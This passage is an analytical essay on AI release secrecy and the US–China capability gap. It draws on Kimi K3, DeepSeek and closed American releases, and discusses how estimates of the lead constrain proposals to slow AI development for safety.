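Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world in July but ninth by mid-September, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, according to an AP report in the South African newspaper Sowetan. Some of those newer models may already have existed in July, which would support scaling01's view that delays in releasing American models made K3 look closer to the frontier than it was.

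The market reaction was also smaller than in 2025. Gordon reports that Nvidia was down 1.2% on the Friday, during a chip selloff that had begun before the launch. Shares in Moonshot's Chinese rival Z.ai fell by almost 30%, which suggests that some investors were worried about price competition rather than a shift in the balance between countries. In *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own*, O'Brien (2026) quotes the analyst Patrick Moorhead, who called the response an overreaction much like the one to DeepSeek.

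K3 is a weaker test of secrecy than DeepSeek's models are. The surprise came on the day of the announcement, so secrecy before the launch could have contributed. Moonshot withheld the weights for up to 11 more days and, according to O'Brien, had not said which hardware it used. The published weights also came with conditions, including that hosting companies with revenue above $20 million in 12 months need a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger.

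Observers had a public clue that scarce chips might hold Moonshot back less than they expected. Fortune (2026) reports that Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said earlier in the year that the company could not simply add computing power and had focused on research and efficiency instead.

### Open and closed releases compared

| Release | What outsiders did not know | For how long | Who was surprised | By how much |
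|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (closed) | That OpenAI had finished its pretraining | About 7 months | The public | Up to 7 months of progress |
| o1 (closed) | How well its method worked | Up to 10 months | Forecasters | About 7 months, after a year on the old trend |
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | Its test results | 6 weeks | The public and security specialists | No clear forecast to compare |
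| DeepSeek V3 and R1 (open) | DeepSeek's total spending | Never fully disclosed | Investors and politicians | Little in capability, much in cost |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | Its scores before launch | Unknown | Software developers | 0–3 months against Sacks's estimate |
| Kimi K3 (open) | Its scores before launch, and its hardware | Unknown | The press, investors and some executives | About zero against the trend, up to 6 months against some forecasts |

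The larger errors about capability in this table involve closed models, which fits the claim that secrecy causes surprise. But all three closed models came from American leaders, and all three open ones came from Chinese followers. A follower's progress is easier to predict because the leader has already shown what is possible and roughly how long it takes. To separate the effect of secrecy from that of leadership, an analyst would need examples of leaders that publish and followers that don't, which this table lacks.

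These six releases were also chosen because people noticed them. thezvi lists nine other notable Chinese releases between R1 and K3, including GLM-5.2, and says none fundamentally changed the game. With R1 and K3, that makes 11, of which two or three caused a shock. Nobody can compile a comparable list of models that stayed secret.

These cases are too few to show how much more often secrecy leads to surprise than publication does. But publication does not always prevent surprise, since DeepSeek surprised investors with a figure that had been public for a month.

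Gul suggests that the number of developers to watch is another cause. Three companies dominate the American frontier, while dozens of Chinese companies build competitive models, including the food-delivery company Meituan and the phone maker Xiaomi. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of beating expectations in a given quarter, independently of the others. The chance of at least one surprise is then 14% with three developers and 79% with 30. An observer with limited time will miss some developers even if they all publish everything.

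### Whether China has a secret advantage

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, argued in ChinaTalk in December 2026 that some Americans suspect China is stronger in AI than its test scores suggest mostly because they are anxious. Benchmarks have consistently put Chinese models months behind, but people in Washington focus on other supposed advantages, six of which Qian examines. Talent, electricity and data are supposed to help China catch up, while commercial success, the popularity of open-weight models and wide use of AI are supposed to make up for weaker models.

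Qian cites research which found that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity cannot replace missing chips. The Chinese language accounts for only about 1.1% of web content, and Chinese platforms share little data with one another. Companies spend a growing share of their computing power on later stages of training, which need specialised data that China's young data industry is less able to supply.

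Qian concludes that people mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for capabilities and single examples for the whole picture, and then overreact to evidence that confirms their fear, as they did with K3. The argument is persuasive about advantages that everyone can see, but it does not settle whether a Chinese company or the Chinese state secretly has a much better model, because Qian relies on benchmarks that cover only models outsiders can test.

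Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, told Axios it was "quite possible" that China had very good private models, and arrogant to assume otherwise. The history of Soviet biological weapons supports this caution, and so do studies of hidden data centres, which cannot rule out a secret site large enough for serious work. A better training method would also not show up in satellite images.

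Chinese developers also seem to be moving away from open source and keeping their best models proprietary, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026). Alibaba, for example, sold Qwen3-Max in 2025 without publishing its weights. If the trend continues, outsiders will know less about how Chinese companies build their models.

But a company that withholds weights usually still sells access to the model, so outsiders can test it. Anthropic also has an interest in the argument, since its paper calls for tighter controls on Chinese competitors. Two months after the paper came out, Moonshot announced the largest open-weight model yet, and the next day Xi Jinping publicly encouraged open source.

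Chinese developers could be secretly ahead only if they held their models back for a long time. If China's released models are six months behind American ones, and American companies hold their models back for six weeks, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, Chinese developers would need to hold theirs back for more than seven and a half months to be ahead. K3 does not fit that pattern, because its training data reportedly ran into early 2026, about half a year before its release.

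Chinese AI executives, who know what their companies have in private, also doubted that China would soon take the lead. In January 2026, the head of Alibaba's Qwen models gave less than a 20% chance that a Chinese company would overtake OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Tang Jie of Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) warned that the gap might be widening. Executives who want access to American chips have reason to understate their progress, and they might not know about a military project. Still, China could plausibly have a hidden model a few months ahead of its public ones, but it is much less likely to have a hidden lead over the United States.

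### How the estimate limits a slowdown

In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should slow down so that safety work could keep up. He proposed placing outside evaluators in every leading company, then having companies in democracies agree on limits, and finally attempting a global agreement. But he argued, in a passage that Qian quotes, that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because if they slow down more, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead.

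The size of the lead therefore limits how much American companies can slow down without losing it. If Chinese developers keep up their pace, a six-month lead would let American companies stop for six months or work at half speed for a year. With a two-month lead, they could work at half speed for only four months, and with a ten-month lead, for 20 months. Differences in disclosure delays alone could make estimates of the lead vary that widely.

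Amodei thinks an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, but by most estimates the present lead is too short to provide it. Anthropic's May paper says better policy might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants tighter chip controls and action against distillation.

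How long the leaders can slow down also depends on whether followers would keep their pace. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that Chinese companies distil American models and so can never get ahead. If he is right, an American slowdown would slow China too, and the United States could slow down for longer than Amodei's rule allows. If Chinese companies can advance without American models to copy, the rule applies in full.

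Qian objects that nobody says how large a lead would be enough. None of the people Qian asked in Washington had a clear answer, and their policies implied that a larger lead was always better. "Get ahead first" could then become a permanent argument against slowing down. First impressions make this more likely. NDTV reports that after K3's launch, Sacks argued that the United States could not risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation.
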